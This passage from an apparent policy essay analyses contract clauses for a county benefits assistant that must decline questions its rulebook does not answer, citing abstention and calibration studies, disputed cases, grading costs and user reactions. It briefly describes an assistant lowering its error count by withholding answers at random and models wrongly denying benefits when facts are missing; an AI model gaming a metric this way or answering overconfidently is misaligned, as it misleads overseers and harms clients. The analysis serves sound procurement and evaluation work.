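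| Test method | Each quarter the office sends 153 canaries and samples 400 real questions. Two policy officers record the right response to each before seeing the assistant's. | An officer who has read a fluent answer may be inclined to accept it. |
| No penalty | A warranted refusal earns the hand-off fee and never counts as an error, a missed target or downtime. | Another term in the contract could otherwise still reward guessing. |
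| Change notice | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, search or threshold, and lets the office retest first. | An integrator should be able to meet this even when the change comes from the model developer. |
| Remedy | The vendor pays an agreed deduction for each quarter outside a limit, up to 25% of that quarter's fee. Missing the same limit twice in a year is a material breach. | The cap tells the vendor the most it can lose in deductions. |

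The grounds deliberately leave out the assistant's confidence. The vendor may still use a confidence threshold, but any refusal of a question that the rulebook answers counts toward the 10% that the coverage floor allows. *Contract2Plan* (2026) describes a system that turns supply contracts into purchasing plans and uses similarly checkable grounds. The system asks for human confirmation when it finds no supporting passage, when clauses conflict, when dates or scope remain unclear, or when a required approval is missing.

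*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses a similarly narrow definition of abstention. An agent has not abstained if it stops silently halfway through a task, or if it expresses doubt but carries out the critical action anyway. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds a measure that would suit the notice requirement, the share of refusals that name the specific unmet condition. It recommends always reporting this alongside the share of hazardous cases the agent stopped and the share of safe cases it completed.

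The coverage floor also prevents an assistant from reducing its number of wrong answers by withholding answers at random. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that random withholding has this effect without improving a single decision. Assistant C gave 78 answers in the office's test, five of them wrong. If it withheld half of its answers at random, it would give only two or three wrong ones, but the same 6.4% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

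The office has to plan the test before it starts collecting data. *Split the Labor* (2026) evaluated a system that could decline cases, but the test data excluded every case with no determinable answer, so the study couldn't measure what declining had achieved.

### Three disputed cases

**Incomplete rulebook.** In its first quarter, the assistant declines 45 of every 100 questions, and the office refuses to pay for a product that "doesn't work". According to the policy officers' records, the rulebook answered only 58 of every 100. The assistant answered 54 of those (93%) and one of the other 42, so 41 of its 45 refusals were warranted. The vendor wins the dispute and earns the hand-off fee for those 41.

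This has happened in practice, though without a dispute. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports. The assistant declined 40% to 70% of queries when its library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000.

Suppose a caseworker asks an AI assistant whether a student grant counts as income. The rule is on page 212 of the rulebook, but the assistant's search misses it, and the assistant replies that the rulebook has no rule on this. The vendor argues that the refusal was honest because, according to the log, the search found nothing.

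The office wins because the clause's test is whether the rulebook has a rule, and the vendor is responsible for the search. The refusal counts against the coverage floor, though the vendor owes nothing unless such refusals exceed 10%. The vendor should also change the reply to "I found no rule", since a caseworker who believes that no rule exists may treat the grant as exempt. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* similarly has the system record whether a search failed or ran properly but found nothing, and forbids replacing either result with a default value such as zero.

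The rule on lodgers covers anyone who pays to use "part of the home". When asked about the driveway, the assistant declines to answer, shows the rule and explains that this might or might not include driveways. The head of the policy unit thinks it obviously does, and refuses to pay the 40-cent hand-off fee. But the two officers who graded the question had disagreed. One recorded that the money counts, and the other that no rule applies.

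The vendor wins, because the officers' disagreement is good evidence that the rule allows two readings. A more capable model wouldn't have solved the problem. Nanda and colleagues separate gaps in a model's knowledge, which more data can fill, from questions that the law leaves open. The head of the policy unit can settle this question by adding a sentence about driveways to the rulebook. After that, declining to answer it would count against the vendor.

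### Can any system meet the limits?

A vendor that relies on a confidence threshold may struggle with unfamiliar questions. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A threshold is therefore likely to let through wrong answers to hard questions and block some right answers to easy ones. Training may not fix this, because abstention learned in one subject often carries over poorly to another (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026).

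The best reply is that a system can check whether it has the necessary facts instead of estimating how sure it is. Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment benefits and left one to four decisive facts out of more than half of them. They gave four AI products the same law and official guidance. On the incomplete questions, the products correctly withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average.

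| System | Correct on complete cases | Correctly undecided on incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions to defer | 68% | 90% |
| Checklist method, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

Detailed instructions made GPT 5.2 defer much more often, but it also deferred in many cases that it could have decided. The researchers' own method, SPEC, largely avoided this trade-off. It first makes a checklist of everything the law requires for a decision, then compares the checklist with the facts of the case. A third step reviews the comparison, and the system decides only if no critical fact is missing. Without the checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases.

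Even a system that refused 89% of canaries would fail the illustrative clause. It would answer about 17 of 153, and 13 answers are enough to show a breach of the 5% limit. The three commercial products that Rosario and colleagues tested all answered at least 16% of their canary trials. Newer models may do better, but a buyer who insists on 5% today could end up with no bidders, or only with bidders who haven't tested their product. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic expectations about accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. The office would do better to have vendors propose their own limit in their bids, hold the winner to it, and require a lower one each year.

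The checklist also doesn't fully answer the objection. If the assistant misreads a rule in the rulebook, no fact is missing, so only a confidence estimate could stop the answer. Real cases are also messier than the ones in the study, with vague statements and facts whose relevance is disputed.

### Long answers

Ravikumar limits the three-outcome proposal to questions with short, definite answers and leaves longer answers as an open problem. A caseworker who asks how to handle a client's change of address might get eight statements in reply. If each independently has a 98% chance of being right, about 15% of such replies will contain at least one error. Grading each reply as a whole would therefore give an error rate far above the 6% ceiling.

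The office can instead grade each statement that affects a client's benefits. Vendors can build the same check into a product. AVA, for example, compares every claim in a draft answer with its sources, calculates how many claims the sources support and how well the sources agree, and abstains if either figure is too low.

Grading each statement doesn't catch omissions. In a test that Nanda and colleagues describe, the best of four models found only 53% of the treaty provisions relevant to a set of legal questions. An answer built from those provisions could be right in every sentence and still leave out about half of what the reader had to do. They suggest presenting such an answer as a list of the rules found, not as a complete account. That helps with lists of duties but not with free-form text such as an appeal letter, so the office should limit the clause to questions with a checkable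 answer.

### Who does the grading?

If two officers each spend ten minutes on each of the 400 real questions, grading takes 133 hours a quarter. At $40 an hour, that costs about $5,300, more than half the $10,000 the office might pay the vendor each quarter.

Counties that follow the same state rules could share the canaries and the grading. A language model could do the first round of grading, but it would need stricter instructions than Kirichenko and colleagues gave their grader, because theirs would let a hedged guess count as an abstention.

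A small county that buys alone has no good solution. One officer could grade 100 questions in about 17 hours, but if six answers were wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. A sample that small would reveal only a serious failure. Such an office should probably keep the canaries, which are quick to grade, and accept that it will measure other mistakes only roughly.

### Small vendors

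*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports on surveys and interviews about selling AI to the US Department of Defense. It found that long, confusing performance specifications are costly and risky for AI firms, and that such barriers affect competition. A clause with ten parts and a quarterly audit could discourage small firms in the same way.

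Small firms can at least meet the technical demands, because abstention doesn't require a huge model. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing while still answering the others. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with about 4 billion parameters can match leading models at judging their own confidence. An integrator could use a checklist like SPEC without training anything, although it needs several model calls per question. The clause grades ordinary replies, so a vendor doesn't need a model that produces a special "abstain" signal. Ravikumar worries that benchmarks requiring such a signal would favour proprietary models.

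The financial risk is harder to remove. A large vendor can absorb the loss of 25% of its fee for a quarter, but a small one may not be able to pay its staff. The office could lower the cap in the first year, but it would then bear more of the cost of wrong answers.

### Users who want an answer

People may prefer a tool that always answers, even when they can tell that its answers are worse. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They also rated a system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.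 The notice requirement in the clause will therefore help most in an office with a fairly complete rulebook, where the tool should rarely need to refuse.

Professional users may react differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of financial decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser always gave advice to one group and sometimes abstained, at random, with the other, but the quality of the advice was the same for both. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did get, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment. It tended to have the opposite effect on everyone else. Experienced caseworkers may react like the self-described experts, though the study measured how expert people felt, not their qualifications.

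Most of the 20 AVA users interviewed also welcomed "I don't know", but one said that after enough refusals "I'm just going to go and use Google." In the final survey, 24% of AVA's users had also used another AI service in the previous week, compared with 80% of people still waiting for access. By then AVA was declining fewer than one query in ten, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would respond to a tool that refuses often. The office can make refusals easier for caseworkers to accept by showing the nearest rule and having the policy unit answer quickly.

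These replies aren't enough for a chatbot that serves the public. Clients are less likely to see themselves as experts on benefits law, and many won't wait two days for the policy unit. A client who gets "I don't know" from the county's chatbot can ask a free chatbot that will guess, and the county has no contract with the free chatbot's vendor.
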